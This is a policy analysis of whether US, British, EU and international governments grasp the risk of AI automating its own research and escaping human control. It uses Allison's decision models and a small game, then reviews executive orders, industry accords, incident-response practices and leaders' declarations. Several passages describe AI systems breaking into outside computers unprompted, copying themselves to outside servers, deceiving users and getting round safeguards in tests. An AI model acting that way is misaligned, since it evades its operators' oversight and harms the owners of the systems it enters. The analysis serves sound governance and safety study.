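*Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) argues that several key claims in Allison's organisational model are logically mistaken, and that it is hard to tell where that model ends and the political one begins. It also argues that he made the rational actor model too easy to criticise by giving the actor complete information, when scholars of international relations had long stressed how uncertain states are about one another. Allison and Philip Zelikow revised the book in 1999. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Barton Bernstein argues that the new edition still did not explain the crisis or resolve some of the conceptual problems of the first.

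These objections weaken Allison's particular models more than his reason for proposing them. Bendor and Hammond accept that it can be useful to analyze a government as many actors, and they offer a clearer way to do it. They describe any model of policymaking by how many decision-makers it has, whether they share goals, how rational they are, and how much they know. These features can vary independently. A single actor may be badly informed, and well-informed actors may disagree, so evidence that officials are aware of the risk does not show that the state will act as one.

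### Who has to know before "the government knows"

The New York Times headlined a 2025 interview with President Biden's former AI adviser, Ben Buchanan, "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". The headline doesn't specify who in the government knows. Suppose an analyst at a government testing centre concludes that a company has automated most of its AI research. If the centre's standard report covers only cyberattacks and biological weapons, the analyst may have no official way to report this. Suppose the finding reaches ministers anyway. The industry ministry wants to leave a successful company alone, the defence ministry wants the company's systems for itself, and the finance ministry objects to the cost of inspections. They settle on a public consultation, which was nobody's first choice. An outsider who saw only the consultation would conclude that the government didn't understand the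 risk, even though everyone involved did.

Something similar happened before the missile crisis. On 4 October 1962, American officials decided to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba, where they suspected there were missiles, but the successful flight didn't take place until ten days later. By Allison's account, much of the delay came from a dispute between the CIA and the Air Force over whose pilots should fly. The government suspected the truth, in the sense that some of its members did, but was still slow to confirm it.

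Treating a state as a single actor can mislead even when its officials share the same aims. Bendor and Hammond point out that team members who each have a partial and imperfect view of a situation still have to work out who should tell what to whom. An energy ministry might notice that a company's electricity use had doubled, while an intelligence agency heard that the company had stopped hiring researchers. Each fact alone has an innocent explanation, but an official who had seen both might suspect that AI had taken over the research. Allison also noticed that organisations shape leaders' options, for example by offering "one real alternative framed by two extremes". A head of government whose options are to ban frontier AI, do nothing or set up a task force will probably choose the task force, however well informed they are.

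The single-actor assumption also distorts the reading of evidence. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is already driving state policy. They cite President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed a month later, and the AI safety institutes that followed. These show that particular officials took the risk seriously enough to act, but they are weaker evidence of a lasting change in what a state believes. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, which a single actor growing steadily more worried would not have done. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their limitations, noting that a party facing an election every four years may make short-term decisions that contradict the country's long-term interest.

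### A worked example

A small game with invented payoffs shows how much internal control can matter. In it, a state chooses between restraint and racing without knowing what its rival will do.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the rival restrains, restraint is worth 4p on average. Racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so restraint is better when p is above 0.5.

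Suppose the rival's leaders will choose restraint with probability 0.8. A state that treats its rival as a single actor will set p at 0.8 and choose restraint, which has an expected value of 3.2, compared with 2.6 for racing. But if those leaders have only a 0.6 probability of making their own agencies and companies comply, p is 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. The expected value is then 1.92 for restraint and 1.96 for racing, so racing is slightly better.

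Better intentions can only partly make up for weak control. With control at 0.6, restraint would be safe for a state only if the rival's leaders chose it with probability above 0.83. If control were below 0.5, restraint would be unsafe even if the rival's leaders were certain to choose it. Weak control at home gives the rival a reason to race, but it does not change which choice is better for a state's own leaders, because a failed attempt at restraint leaves them where racing would have.

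Katzke and Futerman suggest that two states might trust each other once each had proved reliably rational. In this game that would not be enough, because even a perfectly rational leadership may fail to restrain a company. Their other proposal, to watch for the construction of huge data centres, is stronger, because a building site is visible in satellite images whether or not the head of government approved it.

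But the result depends heavily on the payoffs. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, joint restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, joint racing 1 and restraining alone 0. (Their table, read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0, but only this version matches their text.) Restraint is then the better choice whenever p is above one ninth (about 0.11), and 0.48 is well above that. They argue that the worse a race would be compared with joint restraint, the less trust a state needs. Anyone who thinks a race would be disastrous can therefore accept quite loose control on the other side. Whether the rival's leaders can deliver what they promise matters more if a race would be merely harmful.

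### When the simplification is safe

A game with a separate player for each agency, company and faction would be too complicated to yield clear predictions. Bendor and Hammond fault Allison's political model for being too complex in some ways. Abraham and colleagues defend their simple game as a way to distinguish risks inherent in the technology from risks created by incentives, which countries could change by agreement. For that purpose, it hardly matters that no country is really a single actor.

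Threats to survival can bring a government closer to having a single aim. Officials who disagree about trade or industrial policy all want their country to survive, so their separate aims matter less if the danger is plain enough. Crises can have a similar effect because fewer people make the decisions. Graham Allison regarded the Cuban missile crisis as an ideal case for the rational actor model, because a few people made the main decisions under an extreme threat. He chose it partly for that reason, since organisational and political explanations would be hard to dismiss elsewhere if they helped even there.

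But these unifying forces come late. The threat of destruction unites only those who believe in it, and in 2025 many people in Washington still thought warnings about superintelligence were marketing. In October 1962, the American government lost ten days before the president saw photographs of the missiles. His advisers could gather in one room only after the organisations below them had produced this evidence. In an intelligence explosion, little time might pass between the evidence arriving and a decision coming too late to matter.

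Treating a state as one actor is therefore reasonable when asking what would be in its interest, or what a few leaders would do once they agreed that their country was in danger and directly commanded the means to act. Katzke and Futerman's main conclusion is of this kind. It shows that a well-informed state has good reasons not to race, which answers the claim that a state must race to protect its national interest. It is not evidence that any government has understood those reasons.

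Treating a state as a single actor is misleading when predicting whether a government will notice a danger, how quickly it will respond, or whether private companies will obey it. A president can order the armed forces to bomb a rival's data centre, and they exist to carry out such orders. To stop an American company's training run, the president needs someone who knows that the run is happening, a law that permits the order, and an agency able to check that the company has obeyed.

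## What US executive documents say

None of the main White House documents on advanced AI from October 2024 to October 2026 gives an official the power to stop a company's training run. The earliest is the only one in which a president told an office to test whether AI could automate the development of other AI, and President Trump rescinded that document in June 2026. The later documents are more explicit about the danger of AI systems breaking into computers without being told to.

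### Why word counts mislead

Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy papers. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term. Since the order, the number of times US federal documents mention superintelligence has been a very poor measure of how seriously officials take it.

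The new name covers the same technology as the old one. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the order uses the definition of AI already in US law, which includes any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans have set. A spam filter meets this definition, so an agency buying one should now use the term "Super Intelligence" in its advertisement. A researcher counting uses of the term would mistakenly record that advertisement as a sign of concern about superintelligence.

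The official reasons for the name change are all favourable to the technology. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's claims that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the term "artificial intelligence" was new, and that the new name better captures their promise. In early December Trump added that AI "might be too super" at times and that some care was needed, but this was a passing remark and did not direct anyone to act. The public consultation was a poll on Trump's social network. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, against "superior intelligence".

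Comparing how often agencies use the term is no more informative, because they have adopted it unevenly and a count would mostly measure how thoroughly each had updated its website. Giella found a State Department page that introduces Pax Silica, a project to secure the AI supply chain, as the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence but uses "AI" four times further down.

Because of the renaming, officials who want to warn about AI far better than humans also no longer have a separate official word for it and must explain the difference each time. Trump gave the science adviser Michael Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition for Congress. A narrow definition could restore the distinction, but one as broad as the order's would write the confusion into law. Wiley also points out that federal language may come to differ from state laws and international technical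 standards, which still refer to AI.

It is therefore better to look for a description of the danger, whatever the author calls it.

### The six questions applied

This is how the six main texts and bodies address automated research, loss of control, responsibility, triggers, resources and legal force.

| | Automated AI research | Loss of control | Who is responsible | Trigger for action | Money and staff | Who is bound |
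|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **National security memorandum, October 2024** (rescinded June 2026) | Yes, as something to test for | Partly: AI that acts maliciously by itself | AI Safety Institute | None | No set sum | Agencies |
| **AI Action Plan, July 2025** | No | Partly: research on controlling AI | Commerce Department's testing centre; Pentagon's research agency | None | A research programme, no set sum | Nobody |
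| **Executive Order 14409, June 2026** | No | No | Director of the National Security Agency | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | More hiring of cyber specialists, no set sum | Agencies |
| **National security memorandum, June 2026** (White House summary) | No | Partly: systems in use must be "controllable" | Commanders and agency heads | None | A reserve of outside experts; secure computing sites | Agencies |
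| **White House Accord, September 2026** | No | Yes: models must not get into systems in unintended ways | Companies and their boards | None | None from government | Nobody in law |
| **Super Intelligence Force, October 2026** | Not in its announced work | Probably, under "model control" | Four named officials | Incidents that companies report | No budget | Nobody |

Nearly all of these documents name a responsible office, but very few specify an observation that would require that office to act. Order 14409 sets the only measurable threshold, which concerns hacking.

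### Testing for AI that builds AI

President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25) in October 2024. It made the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department the main contact for companies developing the most advanced models, and gave the institute 180 days to test at least two of those models before their release, provided the companies agreed. The tests were to check, among other things, whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously by itself, or automate the development of other models that could do these things.

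That last item shows that someone who helped draft the memorandum had thought about AI building AI. It is still some way from the feedback loop that Chan and colleagues describe, because the tests would have shown whether a model could produce another dangerous model, not whether research as a whole was speeding up. After a bad result, the institute would have told the company and other officials what it had found and recommended ways to reduce the risk, but no one would have been required to hold the model back.

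The *2025 AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration's first broad statement on AI, contains no item on loss of control. It does recognise one of the technical problems behind that risk, that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, and that the Commerce Department's testing centre evaluate advanced models for national security risks. But its stated concern is that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake, not that people might be unable to regain control of it.

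In June 2026 Trump signed a new national security memorandum on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* confirms that the new memorandum "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25, so Biden's public instruction to test for automated AI development is no longer in force. The White House complained that the old memorandum had burdened the use of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. Neither complaint concerns the tests, so the loss of the instruction is weak evidence of what officials think about automated research. The testing centre can still run such tests without a presidential instruction, and the secret parts of national security policy on AI could include one.

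The new memorandum is mainly about getting the best commercial AI into military and intelligence use quickly. Agencies must ensure that the systems they field are "robust, steerable, controllable". This requirement covers AI the armed forces already use, but not systems a company is still training or using only for its own research.

Another provision could make AI systems harder to control. Agencies must ensure that no company or other body can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system on which the armed forces depend. This would prevent a supplier from switching off a system in the middle of a military operation. But if a company discovered that a model it had supplied was deceiving its users, it would also need permission to fix the model or shut it down. How long that takes would depend on who gives the approval, which the White House summary does not specify.

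### Thirty days before release

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is the closest the administration has come to a system for examining AI models before release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up two steps. The first is classified testing of how good AI models are at hacking. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop the tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models". The second is a voluntary scheme that lets a developer give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other selected partners receive it.

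An earlier draft asked for 90 days instead of 30, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The cut matters less than the date the agencies count from. They count the 30 days back from when a company plans to share the model with partners, and by then the company may have been using it internally for months. If a company finished a model in March, used it for AI research and offered it to partners in September, federal testers might first see it in August.

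The tests would also measure the wrong skill for this purpose. A model could be outstanding at AI research and still fall below the hacking threshold. In practice, a model that was excellent at one would probably be good at the other, because both draw heavily on programming. But from a high score the NSA would learn only that the model was dangerous in the hands of a hacker, not how much of the company's research the model was doing.

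The order treats AI as a tool that people use. It directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into a computer, including by "employing AI agents". It does not cover an agent that breaks in on its own initiative, although companies were reporting such cases within weeks of the order.

The order states that nothing in its section on model access authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new AI models. Officials therefore could not use the order as the legal basis for such a requirement, but the clause does not forbid one, and Congress could still create it.

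### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the day of the renaming order, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). The accord followed a series of incidents in which companies' models had got into outside computer systems.

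The companies agreed that anyone training or deploying the most advanced models should have four layers of controls and audits, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In the first layer, staff monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also watch for cyber, biological and chemical risks and make sure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. In the second, a separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the problems it finds are fixed. The third layer is an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the other three.

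If a model in training found a way to copy itself to an outside server, the first team should notice. If the team missed it, the internal checkers should find out why, the outside auditor should judge whether the repair was adequate, and the board committee should hear about all of it. This design is sensible, and it goes further than Order 14409 in covering training as well as deployment, so it includes systems that no customer has seen.

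But the reports go no further than the board. Banks have similar layers of internal control, but government examiners can read their auditors' reports. The four layers give no official that right, so the Accord could work as its signatories intended without the government learning any more about the pace of automated research.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The Accord has no penalties or timetable, though its signatories acknowledged that turning the measures into laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

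### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on Sunday 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). It is a small coordinating group chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, who runs research at the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. They answer to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Stan noted that the Force had no budget and no statutory authority at its launch.

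Its leaders nevertheless warned companies, in the week of its first meeting, that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents or a failure to put things right. Stan reports that the meeting, on 15 October, included no discussion of new laws or rules. The leaders would therefore have to enforce the warning with the powers they hold in their other jobs. Ferguson, for example, was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic at the Federal Trade Commission.

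The Force adopted its charter at the same meeting, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle advanced AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027. In *White House's AI task force gets to work*, Gold (2026) reports that the group also agreed to commission a study of AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability".

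Loss of control would fit under the third heading, but so would much narrower matters, such as who pays when an AI agent damages a customer's files. If the advisers address automated research at all, they will probably do so here. Whether they name a measurable threshold will be better evidence of the government's preparedness than the heading itself.

Michael's job is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The system would help the government see what is happening inside companies, but it would not detect an intelligence explosion that went smoothly, because companies would have nothing to report if their automated researchers broke no rules.

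The day after the meeting, three agencies published the most detailed official text so far on AI that acts against its operators' wishes, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). The Commerce Department's testing centre (now called CAISSI) wrote it with the NSA and CISA, the federal cyber defence agency. It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. *Key Practices* defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that get round the limits their operator has set. The definition excludes cases in which an outsider tricked or sabotaged the model, so it separates loss of control from misuse more cleanly than any of the six main texts does.

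The document advises companies to look for ways agents could copy a model or run it unmonitored, and to build the means to shut agents down quickly. It tells them to design their security on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit its weaknesses. It also recommends recording near misses, running drills and notifying the government when something goes wrong. This advice clearly shows that officials know AI systems can slip out of their operators' control. It is weaker evidence that they expect anything worse, because most of the incidents it covers are ones people can contain and reverse. "Super Intelligence" in the title refers to agents that companies already have, so the term alone doesn't show that a document is about superintelligence.

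On 3 December, the Department of Justice (2026) issued guidance on how prosecutors will judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI. (Giella attributes this guidance to Clayton's group, but the department's announcement refers to its own Super Intelligence Task Force.) *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the nine-page memo cites the Accord and its call for rigorous internal controls. This may give the Accord a little legal weight, because a company under investigation could find it awkward to explain why it had not adopted controls that its own chief executive had endorsed at the White House.

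### The administration's reasons for light rules

The administration's main argument is economic and strategic. In Order 14409, Trump attributes American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to the government's refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them on the day of the Accord. A week earlier, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international bodies that could hold innovation back.

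There is also a security argument against holding models back, and it is a good one for cyberattacks. If criminals and foreign states are going to have AI that finds flaws in software, defenders need equally good AI quickly. Order 14409 calls for officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most advanced models where appropriate. Holding each model back for 90 days would also have delayed these defenders' access to it.

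This argument does not carry over to an intelligence explosion. A hospital can use a better model to repair its software before an attacker arrives, so speed helps the defence. When the danger is that AI research is moving too fast for people to supervise, improving and releasing models faster makes it worse. The administration could reply that falling behind China would be worse still, but the documents assert the importance of leading without comparing it with the risk of losing control.

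The Justice Department says that existing law already covers much of the harm from AI and that the department will not become a "general regulator" of the technology. This is reasonable for fraud and deliberate hacking. Existing law is harder to apply to a break-in that nobody ordered, because American hacking law generally punishes people who enter a system knowingly or on purpose. Prosecutors could examine a company's internal controls instead, but they usually do so after the damage has happened.

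The administration does want some legislation. In March 2026 the White House (2026) proposed a National Policy Framework for AI to Congress. The White House later summarized the framework as covering children, local communities, creative workers, free speech, innovation and the workforce.

None of these reasons depends on superintelligence being impossible or far away. Nobody in these texts argues, as informed sceptics do, that limits on computing power would stop the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, so it is unclear whether senior officials have considered one at all.

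### What RAND would add

In September 2026 RAND published *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*, which can serve as a list of what these documents lack. Its recommended strategy is called Freedom of Action. Because nobody knows how the next stage of AI will go, RAND wants the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises the paper. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which has called for stronger rules than the administration wants.)

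RAND compares seven strategies. At one end is acceleration, which leaves safety to markets and competition on the view that holding AI back is more dangerous than developing it. Others include American dominance, joint development with China, and a worldwide halt that inspectors could verify. The bleakest is a plan for hardened, self-sufficient settlements in case everything else fails. The best choice depends on five unknowns:

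- how close AI is to being too dangerous to be worth its benefits
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist stably
- whether governments can agree to hold back
- whether one country can gain a decisive lead
- whether anyone can suppress a rival's programme

Given that list, the administration's policy makes sense if the danger is distant or if agreements to hold back cannot work. RAND accepts that the case for acceleration is stronger when danger is not close. The policy's weakness is that no one in the executive branch has published what evidence would show that the danger had become close. A government can reasonably bet on acceleration and still decide in advance what evidence would make it change course.

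Several of RAND's proposals have at least partial counterparts in the documents. RAND wants the national security agencies overhauled for AI, and the June memorandum is a start. It also wants the government to understand the most advanced systems at home and abroad, including the computing power behind them, while Order 14409 provides for a voluntary check of one capability shortly before release. RAND's call for expertise in regulating AI is awkward for an administration that promises not to regulate it.

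Two other RAND recommendations have no real counterpart in the federal texts. One is to develop technology to verify international agreements on AI. This would take years, and any later president would need the technology to negotiate a pause. The other is to prepare "break-glass" plans that officials could put into effect in a crisis. The closest thing to these plans in the federal texts is the drills in the *Key Practices*, but companies would run them.

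Clark argues that American strategy is mostly acceleration, like spending everything on a faster car and nothing on seatbelts or brakes. That criticism was fairer when he published it on 21 September than it is now, because the Accord came eight days later and the practices for control incidents the month after. Both are voluntary, however. RAND's central point was that keeping options open costs money, but the Force that is supposed to settle the government's approach by February began without a budget.

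## What British, European and international documents say

Britain's prime minister has described AI building its own successors more plainly than any US document does, but his statement places no obligations on AI companies. The European Union covers the same danger in a technical code that supports a binding law. Most international declarations are vaguer than the British statement and the EU code, but one includes a promise about systems that companies use only internally, which the American order on model testing does not cover.

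### Britain before 2026

In October 2023 the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, published *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, with five scenarios for 2030. In one, a company launches what appears to be AGI, and in another the technology disappoints. The office found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from highly capable systems that were misaligned or badly controlled. The report shows that the idea of losing control of AI had reached the centre of government, although its scenarios don't recommend any action.

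Days later Britain hosted the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. The Bletchley Declaration, which the United States and China signed, warned of possible catastrophic harm and of "unintended issues of control". It committed the signatories to cooperate on research and to meet again. It did not mention AI speeding up AI development.

The 2023 National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies, by contrast treated AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that develops slowly. Its examples were disinformation and lost economic competitiveness, and it did not mention loss of control. The register appeared two months before the scenarios, so it may have been finished before the subject attracted wide attention. Its method may also explain the omission, since it scores sudden emergencies by likelihood and impact, and nobody had a credible estimate of either for loss of control.

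By 2025 ministers and intelligence officials were discussing the risk openly. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to Parliament about the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. He wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The House of Lords Library records that MI5, the domestic security service, included loss of control as a potential future threat in its annual update that October. MI5's head, Ken McCallum, said he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios" but that agencies like his should already be thinking about AI that might evade human control.

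### The statement of 30 November 2026

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham warns that AI is advancing towards systems that could build themselves without human control, which he calls "a dangerous tipping point". He uses the technical term, recursive self-improvement, for the point at which AI research needs no people. This is a clear yes to the first two of the six questions, on automated research and loss of control.

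The day before, the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent the prime minister a four-page letter. He read parts of it to a committee of MPs, as the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows. The institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was accelerating development. It was "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

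*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the letter also cited OpenAI's estimate that its research agents' usage in September was worth roughly twice what the company paid its researchers, excluding shares. This is part of the spending split that Chan and colleagues want to use to estimate r, the returns to research effort. The missing part is the cost of computing power for experiments, which might stop an intelligence explosion.

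So the British government has heard a careful version of the argument from its own specialists. It is harder to judge, after less than a week, whether the government believes the argument enough to change its decisions. Burnham has set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He will also put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, but he had already promised that in September. He had telephoned or was about to telephone the heads of three leading companies to ask how worried they were, which suggests some concern, since a prime minister's time is scarce.

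He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The first guardrail would prevent loss of control if anyone knew how to implement it. Faisal quotes the institute's warning that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The institute added that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A government that took both the guardrail and the warning literally would have to stop companies from building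 more capable systems until the methods existed, which Burnham did not propose.

The other guardrails are achievable. Burnham went further on the third in the hearing than in the written statement, telling MPs that the independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", much as Chan and colleagues suggest. If these experts could see research records and report to a government, it would know what the labs were developing long before a model's release.

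For now, however, Burnham has only asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing. The weakness of relying on requests was already apparent in September. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report from that month that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. When an opposition leader raised the report in Parliament, Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and added that it could also provide solutions.

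The only bill in his November statement is on cyber security. It would bring data centres under security rules and require the firms it covers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. That reporting rule would cover a criminal break-in at a data centre where a company was training a model. It would not require the company to report that its own automated researchers were making five years of progress there in six months, if no attack was involved.

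The funding has a similar emphasis. Burnham pointed to £500 million in the Budget, on top of an earlier £200 million, but the new sum has to cover AI-powered cyber defences, the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, and the testing of frontier models. The statement does not specify how much will go to testing. It also does not explain how anyone would recognise the tipping point, so readers cannot tell whether the government would act if, for example, AI's share of Anthropic's research rose from 26% to 60%.

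### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places extra binding duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk once its training has used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents.

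None of those duties mentions automated AI research or loss of control by name. The nearest wording is in recital 110, one of the numbered paragraphs in the law's preamble, which help courts interpret the law but create no duties themselves. The recital refers to models that copy themselves or train other models, and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The last phrase also appears in the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding diplomatic statement from 2023. Its inclusion in the preamble to a law a year later is a reason not to dismiss declarations entirely.

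The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess four risks for every model covered, including loss of control. It defines loss of control much as researchers do, as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include models that create or improve other AI models on their own. A separate list of capabilities for companies to consider includes the ability to automate AI research.

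Signatories must divide each risk into tiers and decide which tiers they will accept. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. For example, a company might write that its current models can carry out single experiments, and that by the following summer it expects to have one that can run a whole research project. An official who received that estimate would have several months' warning. Of all the provisions in these texts, this one best specifies what observation triggers action.

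But the companies define the tiers themselves, and METR's reviewers have shown how hard it can be to decide whether a model has crossed such a threshold. Companies can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, and show by other means that they comply with the Act. The Act still requires these companies to deal with systemic risks, but they can dispute whether automated research is one.

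A bigger gap concerns models that companies never release. The Act applies when a company places a model on the European market. Recital 97 suggests that a model used purely for internal processes can fall outside it, as long as those processes are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. If a Californian company trained a model far better at AI research than anything it sells, and kept it private to deny rivals the same advantage, the EU could regulate the products that the model helped to build but might have no right to information about the model itself. This gap hardly mattered for most of the past few years because companies released their best models quickly, but in an intelligence explosion they might have good commercial reasons to withhold them.

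### Leaders' declarations

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026). The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States, China, Britain or France. The appeal remained open to others, and Stanciuc counted 21 countries the next day in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

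The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently got round safeguards in tests and broken into real-world systems, and that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. They asked UN members to "explore" creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". The leaders did not define these thresholds, and most government texts also lack an agreed one. A meeting of states might be a slow way to respond once a model had crossed a threshold.

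The leaders also demanded mandatory testing and independent evaluation from companies, but they did not commit to passing the laws that would make testing mandatory. The tests would come before deployment, so, like the American ones, they could miss months of internal use. Mark Brakel (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, in *We must pressure AI companies*. He said companies should immediately limit recursive self-improvement, which the leaders had not mentioned.

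Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Companies signed this one too, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The Prime Minister of Canada's copy, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists six states and notes that the statement is still open, while the Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

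The signatories name loss of control as a risk arising from growing autonomy or misalignment. Developers promise to put in place ways to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". On paper, this closes the gap that matters most in an intelligence explosion, because a company would already have the means to stop automated researchers that started to behave strangely, even if it had never sold the model. However, the promise covers only operations within the developer's control. The developer could not shut down a model that had copied itself to somebody else's server, even though a shutdown would be most urgent then.

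Governments and companies also agreed to strengthen arrangements for sharing information about "AI control incidents" and early signals of serious harm. A sudden jump in the pace of automated research could count as such a signal, but the text does not list it. The Paris Call does not mention superintelligence, AGI or AI that does AI research.

Several of the promises are also easy to keep. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate", and signatories will comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which requires nothing of a company where no authority has done so. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, and notes that there are no shared limits on risk. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but his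 government did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

The Manchester Compact might do better on membership, because the United States and China both belong to the G20. But winning US support could require weaker wording, because the Trump administration dislikes new international bodies.

### The United Nations and the scientific reports

Two weeks after the Paris meeting, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he made the appeal in Barbados on 23 November, at the end of a special summit on AI safety. He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI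 risks* (2026) quotes him as saying there, "We must ensure that our ability to govern the technology evolves just as quickly".

A year is an ambitious deadline by the UN's standards, but it could be too long in an intelligence explosion, and the Secretary-General can only ask that it be met. The next day, he told the Security Council that the framework should include common baselines for frontier systems and common methods for verifying risks. Several of the dangers he then described were different, such as AI that selects military targets and AI-driven falsehoods, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

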